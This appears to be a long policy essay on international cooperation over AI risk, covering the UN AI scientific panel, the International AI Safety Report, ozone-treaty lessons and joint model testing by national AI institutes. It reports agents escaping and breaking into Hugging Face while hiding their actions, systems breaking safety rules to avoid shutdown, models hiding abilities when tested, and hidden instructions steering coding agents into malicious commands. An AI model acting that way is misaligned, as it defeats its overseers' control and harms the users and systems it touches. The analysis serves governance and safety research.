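Anyone who warns that a technology is dangerous also tells people that it is powerful. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be interested in them. The letter helped start the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

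Confidence that a weapon will work can outweigh fear of it and start an arms race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident of success. Research became secret and spending rose sharply. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues judged this very unlikely and went ahead with the first test, though they kept worrying about it until the test was over.

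Political leaders can draw the same lesson from warnings about AI. In 2017 President Putin said that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world", and leaders who believe this have a reason to hurry.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore caution against hype that makes progress look faster and more certain than it is. Their example, from 2023, was the excitement over large language models when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away. The example is less convincing now because these models have improved so quickly since. Their advice is good but hard to follow when nobody knows which claims are exaggerated.

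People can't avoid a danger they have never heard of, so silence isn't a safe alternative. A government or company can instead disclose what went wrong and which safeguards would have helped, while withholding the methods and any comparison with rivals. This won't always work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, other developers needed to know how the agents had escaped, but that information would also help anyone who wanted to copy them.

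### The pandemic warning of 2019

Even a correct warning may change very little. On 18 September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published *A World at Risk*, which asked political leaders to take seven urgent actions to prepare for health emergencies. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the president of the World Bank had set up the board. The board warned that a fast-moving pathogen could kill tens of millions of people and disrupt economies, according to PreventionWeb's *World at risk of pandemics that could kill millions, panel warns*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security report assesses preparedness for high-impact respiratory pathogen* (2019) describes a study the board had also commissioned on readiness for a deadly respiratory disease.

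Doctors in Wuhan identified the first cases of Covid-19 that December, and the disease went on to kill millions.

Three months was far too short a time to prepare, so it would be unfair to blame the disaster on governments' neglect of this one report. But expert panels had also made many recommendations after the influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, and governments and international bodies had carried out many of them poorly or not at all (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen*, 2019). The board described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments make an effort when a threat is serious and forget about it afterwards. At the launch, the head of WHO admitted that the message was not new and that "we have not been listening" (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, 2019).

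The board knew roughly how bad a pandemic could be, but not when one would come or how much preparation would be enough. The student groups failed under the same conditions. A government can also always delay preparing by another year. If the chance of a pandemic is 2% a year, a government expecting four years in office has about a 92% chance of leaving before one arrives. If it paid for preparations, a later government would probably get the credit.

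This example is prone to hindsight bias, because people remember the warnings that came true. Governments receive many others and can't act on them all. Still, disease experts agreed about pandemics far more than AI experts agree about loss of control, and pandemics had happened many times before. Governments are probably less likely to act on a warning about AI that rests on forecasts alone.

### Red lines and if-then commitments

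If scientists cannot find a threshold, governments could agree on one. A red line is a limit that all parties promise not to cross. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular precaution if a particular sign appears. For example, a developer might promise that if tests find its model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until the safeguards have been shown to work. Several AI companies have set commitments like this for themselves, which means they can also change them.

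If-then commitments are attractive because the parties don't have to agree on how likely the danger is. A government that thinks a capability is decades away believes it gives up little by promising to restrict it, while one that expects the capability next year gets protection when it needs it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open appeal launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including several Nobel laureates. The call left the choice of limits to governments but suggested some, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human permission. Governments look very unlikely to meet the deadline.

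A negotiated line lacks the certainty that made the experiments succeed. If a group fell one token short of a known threshold, every member lost €15, but a state knows that it may suffer nothing if it goes one step past a red line. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to determine their threshold because a political one would not be credible. In 2009 governments adopted 2°C of warming as the limit. A year later they were discussing 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement mentions both. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) warns that people confuse such policy targets with real properties of the climate.

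Suppose a group in the students' game doesn't know where between 100 and 200 tokens the threshold is, and agrees to contribute 150 tokens, or 15 each. A student who contributes only 10 saves €5. The chance of disaster rises by 5 percentage points, which costs that student €0.75 on average, and the missing tokens cost another €0.25. The student therefore gains €4 by cheating. The agreement would hold if every cheat were caught and fined more than €4. If the group caught only half of them, the fine would have to be more than €8.

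Keeping to that line would still leave a 50% chance of disaster. A safer line would need stronger enforcement. A line of 200 tokens would remove the danger, but cheating would then pay €8, so the fine would have to be twice as large.

The groups of students that failed lacked a reason to keep their word. They had no difficulty agreeing on a target, and had proposed higher targets than the groups that succeeded. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend treaties that give countries a reason to comply. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so a country loses more by staying out than it saves. The MARPOL treaty on oil pollution from ships relies on technical standards that become more worthwhile for each country as others adopt them. Refusing to sell AI chips could likewise give countries a reason to respect red lines, provided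 the countries that control the supply were willing to bind themselves too.

Inspectors must also be able to recognise the line. "No AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons" is fairly clear, although it would be hard to check inside another country's command system. "No system that can copy itself" depends on a test, and experts may disagree about whether a model has passed. Developers could also train a model to stay just below the limit on the test, or hurry towards the limit because everything short of it is allowed. In Hurlstone's experiment, some groups aimed for the middle of the range, which is a reason to draw the line well before the point where experts expect trouble.

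Governments will probably first accept the limits that require them to give up the least. A ban on handing control of nuclear weapons to a machine would be easy to keep, because no government gains much by doing so. A limit on AI systems that improve other AI systems would address a much greater danger, but it would also forbid some of the most valuable work that AI companies now do.

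## International scientific panels on AI

The students in the threshold experiments all got the same facts from an experimenter they trusted. Governments have no such shared source on AI and instead hear about it from their own advisers, companies that sell it and rivals with reasons to bluff. They may therefore disagree about a danger before they discuss what to do. An international scientific panel tries to give them a common set of facts to start from.

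Governments first write the panel's mandate and choose its members. The members draft a report on the published research, and reviewers check it. Only findings that reach consensus go in. The panel then publishes the report and gives it to governments, which decide what to do. The process can fail at any of these steps. For example, a narrow mandate can leave out the worst danger, and governments can ignore an excellent report.

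### The UN panel's members and mandate

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is the first global scientific body on AI. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The vote on the appointments was 117 to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. American opposition is a problem for a panel meant to produce an account of AI that all countries share, because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

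The members come from 37 countries, and the United States, China and Germany each have two. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority unless they balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. The range of countries helps with legitimacy. To protect their credibility, members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other body. One member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Members from the leading companies add knowledge of those companies' systems, but having many of them would make the panel hard to trust.

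The panel's mandate is to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts once a year, with shorter briefs in between. This mandate leaves two large gaps. The panel runs no tests of its own, so it depends on what companies and researchers publish. It is also not allowed to study military AI, so it cannot assess the risk that one state will attack another's data centres to stop it from getting ahead. Such an attack may be among the largest losses from non-cooperation.

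### Review and the consensus rule

Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. This gives them a stake in the text but also a chance to weaken it. The AI panel's findings need no approval from the UN or its members. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said at the UN launch briefing that people who had seen the disputes over the IPCC's summaries had advised this separation. The drawback is that no government has endorsed the findings.

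The first report also had little time for review. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair and a journalist from the Philippines, said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. They planned to consult outside experts more widely later. The summary contains a minor error that a slower review would probably have caught. In it, the members write that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60%, applies only to the United States, and is based on a comparison with 1940.

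The report contains what the members broadly agree on, and no member has to endorse every point. The panel doesn't put a number on broad agreement, but there is a clear reason not to require unanimity: one or two doubters could then remove most of the report. If each of 40 members independently has a 95% chance of accepting a sound finding, all 40 will accept it only 13% of the time, while at least 36 will accept it 95% of the time.

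Even when panel members broadly agree, their joint statements tend to be cautious. Ressa explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and called the result "the minimum we all agree on". Governments should therefore read the report as a lower limit on the members' concern, not as their best estimate of the danger.

### What the panel found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven domains:

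- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so they could hide what they can do. Outsiders can also take over agents. In one study, attackers hid instructions in material read by widely used coding agents, which then ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

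These are joint risks because agents and attackers can reach computers in any country. The panel thinks rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could prevent a "race to the bottom" among companies and countries. This agrees with Dafoe's forecast about losses, but the panel does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is or how much cooperation would reduce the risk. It adds that poorer countries are especially exposed because they depend on foreign software and are less able to respond. Safeguards also fail more often in languages for which developers have little training data.

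The findings on benefits are more concrete. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and an existing network of clinics ensured that patients got treatment. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, but students who had relied on it did worse when tested later. A tutoring system that gave hints improved practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results.

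Most of these benefits depend on clinics, teachers and good design, which a country can largely provide for itself, so they are not gains from cooperation. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel says that a fair share in AI's promise will depend on "the informed decisions nations make together". The panel's report supports this for some benefits. For example, monitoring systems that use AI track food security in more than 90 countries, which no single country could easily do. More than 1,000 languages have the social and digital foundations for AI but remain unserved, and countries that share a language could split the cost of serving it. The panel also suggests that countries may need to pool data, money, computing power and talent to develop advanced AI at all.

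The panel does not settle how large the total gain would be. Economic forecasts differ by a factor of ten or more, and the panel lists productivity and jobs among the subjects it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about.

The panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of these models. 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Most countries also lack the experts to assess the most capable models.

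The governments least able to reduce the danger learn the most from a shared report. Kenya, for example, may learn a lot from it but has no frontier laboratory to restrain. The American and Chinese governments have far more influence over developers and better information of their own. They benefit from the panel mainly by learning that the other government has read the same report and that the other country's scientists accept it.

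### Geneva and after

The panel presented its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In March, UN Secretary-General Guterres had told the panel's members that their work would help governments move from competing claims to shared facts, and then to workable solutions (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The dialogue is meant for the second step, from facts to solutions. Every state can use it to look for common ground, but it cannot impose rules.

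When the report came out, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). But governments knew about the danger of a pandemic before 2019 and still failed to prepare. If they are really delaying action on AI because of cost and rivalry, removing ignorance as an excuse will change little.

By OpenAI's account, the agents that later broke into Hugging Face first got online on 8 July, the day after the dialogue ended. The panel responded on 21 September with its first thematic brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to Bengio, researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

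The panel's more immediate lesson from the break-in is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its graver lesson is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. The brief also raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat uncertainty as a sign of safety either. This is a fair reading of an incident that did limited damage, but the panel doesn't tell governments where the threshold lies, which was the information that helped the students most.

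On the same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, following an initiative by the leaders of Finland and Norway. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres welcomed it and noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The declaration is a sign of interest, but it can't be credited to the panel because the initiative began separately from the brief. It also doesn't bind the other 171 UN members.

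The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* web page.

### The International AI Safety Report

A second body was already doing similar work. Its *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) presents a review by more than 100 experts of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it creates and how to make it safer. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for this series of reports, and the British government supports its production.

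| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The UN General Assembly | The countries at the Bletchley summit |
| Who writes it | 40 members appointed by the Assembly | A chair and over 100 experts |
| What governments do | Choose the members | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser |
| Who decides on the text | The members | The chair and the experts |
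| How it treats disagreement | Includes what members broadly agree on | Describes where experts differ |
| Main subject | Benefits, risks and impacts, except military ones | Capabilities, risks and safety |
| When it appears | Yearly, with briefs in between | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in late 2025 |

How a panel treats disagreement matters most for joint risks. Suppose a third of experts put the risk of a disaster at 1%, a third at 5% and a third at 20%. They can all agree that the risk is at least 1%, but their average estimate is almost 9%. In the earlier spillover example, a state held back only if it thought the risk was above 6%. A government that mistook the agreed minimum for the best estimate would therefore go ahead, but it might well hold back if it saw the whole range.

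Presenting a range of opinions also has a weakness, because a government can pick the expert it likes. The Safety Report has nevertheless included dissent. Its 2024 interim version contains an objection from Ireland's adviser, who worried that the report's language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did.

The Safety Report covers several risks that cross borders, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Its remit leaves less room for benefits, so it does little to help governments learn what they could gain by cooperating. The UN panel covers both risks and benefits, which could make its report more acceptable to countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

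Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel relies on the Safety Report for some of its main points about risk and governance. Governments should therefore treat agreement between the two as weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

### What the ozone panels did differently

The Montreal Protocol is the best historical test of whether expert panels can help states cooperate. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established the cause of that loss. At first it required countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the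 end of the 1990s.

The protocol also required governments to have experts reassess the evidence at least every four years. One panel measures the state of the ozone layer, and another studies how ozone loss affects health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, works out what can replace the harmful chemicals and at what cost. Its committees cover different uses of the chemicals, such as refrigeration, foam and fire-fighting, and many of their members have worked for companies that used them.

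Electronics makers, for example, relied on a CFC to clean circuit boards. Engineers from rival companies shared what they knew and found that they could clean the boards with water or citrus-peel solvents, or solder in a way that left almost nothing to clean off. Some companies saved money by switching. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Where no substitute was ready, as with some asthma inhalers, the technology panel reviewed requests for exemptions.

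This changed countries' payoffs as well as what they knew. In the FAO's version of Barrett's repeated game, many more countries could sustain full cooperation when cleanup was cheaper. A panel that finds a cheaper substitute can therefore make an agreement possible without showing that the danger is greater than countries thought.

Expert advice was only one reason the Montreal Protocol worked. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, a fund helped developing countries pay for the switch to substitutes, and some chemical companies expected to profit from selling them. Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

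AI lacks several of the conditions that helped, most importantly a substitute that does the same job without the danger. A refrigerator can run on a different gas, but an AI system's ability to find software flaws is both useful and dangerous. The UN panel reports that advanced models helped raise monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser from about 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Criminals could use such a model to find the flaws first, but a ban would also take it away from defenders.

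Something like a substitute does exist for some uses. The panel considers single-task AI easier to govern in high-stakes work than general-purpose systems. For instance, a hospital could use a program that only reads scans, and not use general chatbots for diagnosis. But a single-task system wouldn't satisfy a company or government that wants general ability.

Cheating is also easier to detect with CFCs than with AI, because scientists can measure CFCs in the air, while no instrument can detect a dangerous AI model from a distance. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Electronics companies could also share cleaning methods because they didn't sell them, whereas AI companies would often have to reveal how their main product works. Some governments may also expect AI to help them dominate their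 rivals, which none expected from making more CFCs.

The ozone panels also reported to governments that could act quickly on their findings. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty, so a finding that a substitute works can soon become a rule. The Geneva dialogue has no similar power to act on the UN panel's findings.

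Part of the ozone model could still apply to AI. In its September brief, the panel reviewed practices from other high-risk fields, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. Engineers could work out how much each would cost an AI developer and how much useful ability its systems would lose. If some proved cheap, governments would have less reason to wait for their rivals.

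### The objection that the panel is political

The UN calls the panel's mandate strictly scientific. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the members already make political choices when they decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk and which ways of governing AI deserve attention. In his view, the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and necessary. The panel warns that a few companies hold too much power, but it also recommends investments that would make poorer countries more dependent on those companies.

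Bengio defends the panel's approach by arguing that mixing facts with preferences compromises the facts. The panel therefore describes the evidence, while governments at the dialogue decide what they want. He said that if the panel made recommendations, its work would become politicised and governments would trust its evidence less. Ressa added that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions.

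This answers the charge that the panel tells governments what to do, but only partly answers McNeil's. Forty people can agree on every fact in a report and still have made a political choice about which facts to include. The panel admits that it covers only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, and science alone cannot establish what is pressing. The panel also makes statements that may be right but are close to recommendations. It writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and developers.

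McNeil's case also has limits. The panel discusses at length the dependence that worries him, warning that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over AI. It suggests models that users can download and run themselves as a partial remedy. Refusing all foreign AI would also be a political choice, one that would avoid the dependence but might mean giving up better health care.

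A panel cannot select its subjects without making value judgements, but it can make those judgements visible by explaining why it chose some risks and left out others. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments openly set many of the questions that the experts answered. The UN panel says it is ready to take on tasks from member states, which would bring it closer to that arrangement. Taking on such tasks could also let powerful governments keep awkward questions off the list, as they have already done with military AI.

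### When the evidence comes too late

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Ressa said that policy fails both when policymakers wait for evidence and when they act without any.

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 100 if it is. A precaution costing 2 would prevent the loss. A government can pay for it now or wait a year for conclusive evidence.

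- If it acts now, it pays 2 whether or not the danger is real.
- If it waits and has a 10% chance of learning the truth too late, its expected cost is 0.1 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2), or about 1.2, so waiting is better.
- If it waits and has a 30% chance of learning too late, its expected cost is 0.1 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 2), or about 3.1, so acting now is better.

The two options cost the same when the chance of being too late is about 18%. The government can therefore have good reason to act even though the danger is probably not real. But if the precaution cost 10 instead of 2, the government would do better to wait in both cases. The panel doesn't supply such figures, and forecasters can give only rough ones.

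Annual reports make the delay longer. The data in the July report ran only to May 2026, so a government still relying on it at the next dialogue would be using year-old figures. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long over that year. The ozone panels could report every four years because the amount of CFCs in the air was growing by only about 4 or 5% a year in the 1980s.

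Research on AI's effects also takes time. Bengio pointed out that studies of employment often take a year or two, during which AI keeps improving. More frequent reports would not help much if the studies they summarized were just as old.

The Safety Report has added short updates to address this problem, and the UN panel publishes thematic briefs. The first brief appeared about ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, which is quick for an international body. Ten weeks would be far too slow if an AI agent were still at large, but emergency response is not a scientific panel's job. A panel can do more by helping governments draft if-then commitments, which would let them act on the first reliable report without waiting for the next annual meeting.

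## Joint testing and joint safety research

Several governments have public institutes that, unlike the UN panel, test AI models themselves, and some of these institutes now test models together. Testers in one country may notice a danger that testers elsewhere would miss, for instance because it appears only in the first country's language. Two institutes may also discover that they disagree about a model only because they measured it differently. A government that sees only the conflicting scores can't tell whether the model or the method is responsible, and may suspect a trick if one score comes from a rival.

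### Three institutes and one maths test

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the US company Meta, on the same primary-school maths problems. Their network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), reported that the model got 96.4% right in the American test but only 89.9% in Singapore's, although both institutes had shown it the same eight worked examples. Staff compared their code and the model's full answers, and found that their programs differed in how they extracted the final answer and in how much they let the model write. A model that can solve a problem may still be marked wrong if the program cuts it off too early. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

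On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. All three teams ran the test correctly, but the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two kept theirs basic. If governments had set a red line at 80, the model would have crossed it in one country and not in the other two. Governments would therefore have to agree on both the red line and how hard testers should try to get a model's best performance.

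Both tests were too easy to reveal much about the model. The institutes knew this and used them to practise working together.

### Safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, in early 2025, Singapore's institute led safety tests in ten languages on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Its partners helped translate more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). An AI model judged the answers, and people who spoke the language checked its judgments.

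One model answered acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. Against jailbreaks, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. These weaknesses also matter outside Japan, Korea and East Africa, since anyone with translation software can write to a model in Kiswahili. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

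Speakers of Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages noticed that the models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions. The AI judge often accepted such answers because of the warning. In Japanese, the judge disagreed with the human annotators in 18.9% of cases.

Some differences came from national laws. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but the Canadian annotators pointed out that its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Helping someone copy the poem may be legal in one country and illegal in another, so two institutes could mark the same answer differently and both be right.

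### Agents that seem safe because they fail

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In these tasks, two agents could use simulated tools to do things like send emails or move money. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal money or private data. Kenya's institute contributed ten tasks on fraud.

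The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, far less than the models in the second exercise, but the two exercises used different models and tasks. An agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or being unable to finish it, so the pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a result of 46% by about 8 percentage points either way.

The Farsi results show why it helps to have speakers of the language read the transcripts. On harmless tasks, including those with hidden instructions, the agents appeared safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute's annotators suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The agents' tools failed more often in Farsi, and agents that started a harmful task often completed it in English but only partly in Farsi. The annotators expect the models to become less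 safe in Farsi as they get better at it, which is not apparent from the scores alone. Weak ability may still be hiding unsafe behaviour in newer agents. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven agents did 8.8 to 18.4 points worse on ordinary tasks in ten other languages than in English.

The British institute led a second strand, on cybersecurity, in which two openly available models tried to solve 119 hacking puzzles. The institutes varied the settings to see which affected the results. Doubling the amount of text a model could use made almost no difference, but faults in the tests lowered the scores. One puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of one model's 10 attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.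 A government that saw only the low scores might have underestimated how dangerous the models were.

The institutes also applied lessons from the second exercise. They used two AI judges instead of one, recorded whether the agents' output made sense, and kept the judges' verdicts separate so that they wouldn't influence the human annotators. The judges still disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. In one task, they classed moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

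### The network in 2026

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

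Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to score answers the same way every time, but to vary the prompts when measuring the most a model can do. This advice would have explained the disagreement over the reading test. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, all of which matter for incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. Members plan to focus on agents next.

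Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no joint exercise published after July 2025. The network's published results are therefore a year older than the break-in, and they come from much weaker agents. The United States helped lead the first exercise, but the reports on the other two don't list it among the participants. (It did supply software for some of the hacking puzzles.)

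China is not a member of the network, which left it out at the start. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its equivalent of an AI safety institute (DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025)). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the association had an opportunity to meet foreign counterparts at a conference in Shanghai that summer, and describes obstacles to the association's influence.

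Friendly countries have therefore learned from the exercises how to compare results, but the exercises have not shown how rivals would settle a disagreement. Rivals would probably also want to divide the work differently. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while there is no record of Kenya or Canada running one in any exercise. Kenya wrote tasks and checked answers in Kiswahili, but it had to rely on Singapore to run the tests. China and the United States would each be very unlikely to accept the other's results if they had to rely on the other to run the tests. If the two governments carry out their plans to exchange testing practice, each will need to be able to repeat the other's tests.

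### What rivals could research together

Joint research is riskier than comparing test results, because it may produce something a rival can use. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. This made chatbots less likely to say harmful things, but also much more useful. When safety research makes AI more capable as a side effect, the gain is called a capability externality.

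Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine this risk and three others. Joint work could:

1. make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways
2. help a rival catch up or pull ahead
3. expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid
4. give a rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

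They apply these four tests to verification research, protocols (written procedures and good practice), infrastructure such as shared computers and software, and evaluations of what models can do and how safely they behave. The table summarizes their reasoning.

| | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of secrets | Openings for harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if inspectors only confirm known claims | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | Hidden back doors | Well suited |
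| Protocols | Very little on established topics | Minimal | Little, if sensitive topics are left out | No access to systems, but states may bend standards to their advantage | Well suited |
| Infrastructure | Possible, though perhaps small | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse and tampering | Harder |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Yes, if partners share ways to get the best out of a model | Depends on the subject | Few with shared questions, more with joint tests | Harder |

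Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperation in the two harder areas. They also leave assessing the benefits of each area to later work, so the table can't show where cooperation would be most worthwhile. For example, a protocol that only describes what every developer already does is very safe to share but may achieve little.

A common definition of an AI incident is a good candidate for cooperation. American and Chinese experts could agree, for instance, that an agent leaving its test environment without permission counts as one. The definition wouldn't make any model more capable or help either side catch up. The experts could write it without access to each other's systems and without describing past incidents, though a reporting form that asked exactly how an agent escaped would be more sensitive. The main danger is that one government might push for a definition that excludes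 its own companies' failures, but the other could see this in the draft and object.

A joint test of whether a model can help attack a power grid is much riskier. The test would not directly improve the model, although developers might treat a hard test as a target. But testers would need methods for bringing out the model's full ability, and a rival could use those methods to improve its own models. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, began as a way of getting better answers, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A rival trying to build a better cyberweapon could also use the test to measure its progress. Realistic questions could reveal how real grids work and where they are weak, and joint testing might require each side to give the other access to its systems.

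A joint test for false or biased answers belongs to the same area of research but avoids most of these problems. Governments would therefore do better to judge individual projects than whole areas.

### When a leak costs more than it saves

The security objection to joint research is strongest when a method speeds up a rival's work a lot but makes its AI only slightly safer. Suppose a rival's AI carries a 5% risk of a disaster in which each state would lose 100, as in the earlier spillover example. The leading state has a safety method that would lower the risk to 3%, so sharing it would reduce the leader's expected loss by 2. But the method would also speed up the rival's work, and the leader values each month of its lead at 1. The leader should therefore share the method only if the rival would gain less than two months from it.

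If the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, the method saves the leader 20, and sharing is worthwhile unless the rival gains more than 20 months. A larger joint risk can therefore justify sharing research even if doing so gives the rival some capability. This is one way Dafoe's forecast of larger losses would favour cooperation, provided both governments believe in the danger.

A government can't take back a method it has shared, and it won't know in advance how many months the rival will gain. A smaller lead could also make the leader less careful, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Sharing would then do more harm than the lost months alone. But keeping a method secret gains the leader nothing if the rival would soon learn it anyway. Researchers published the step-by-step instruction, so anyone could use it without a joint project.

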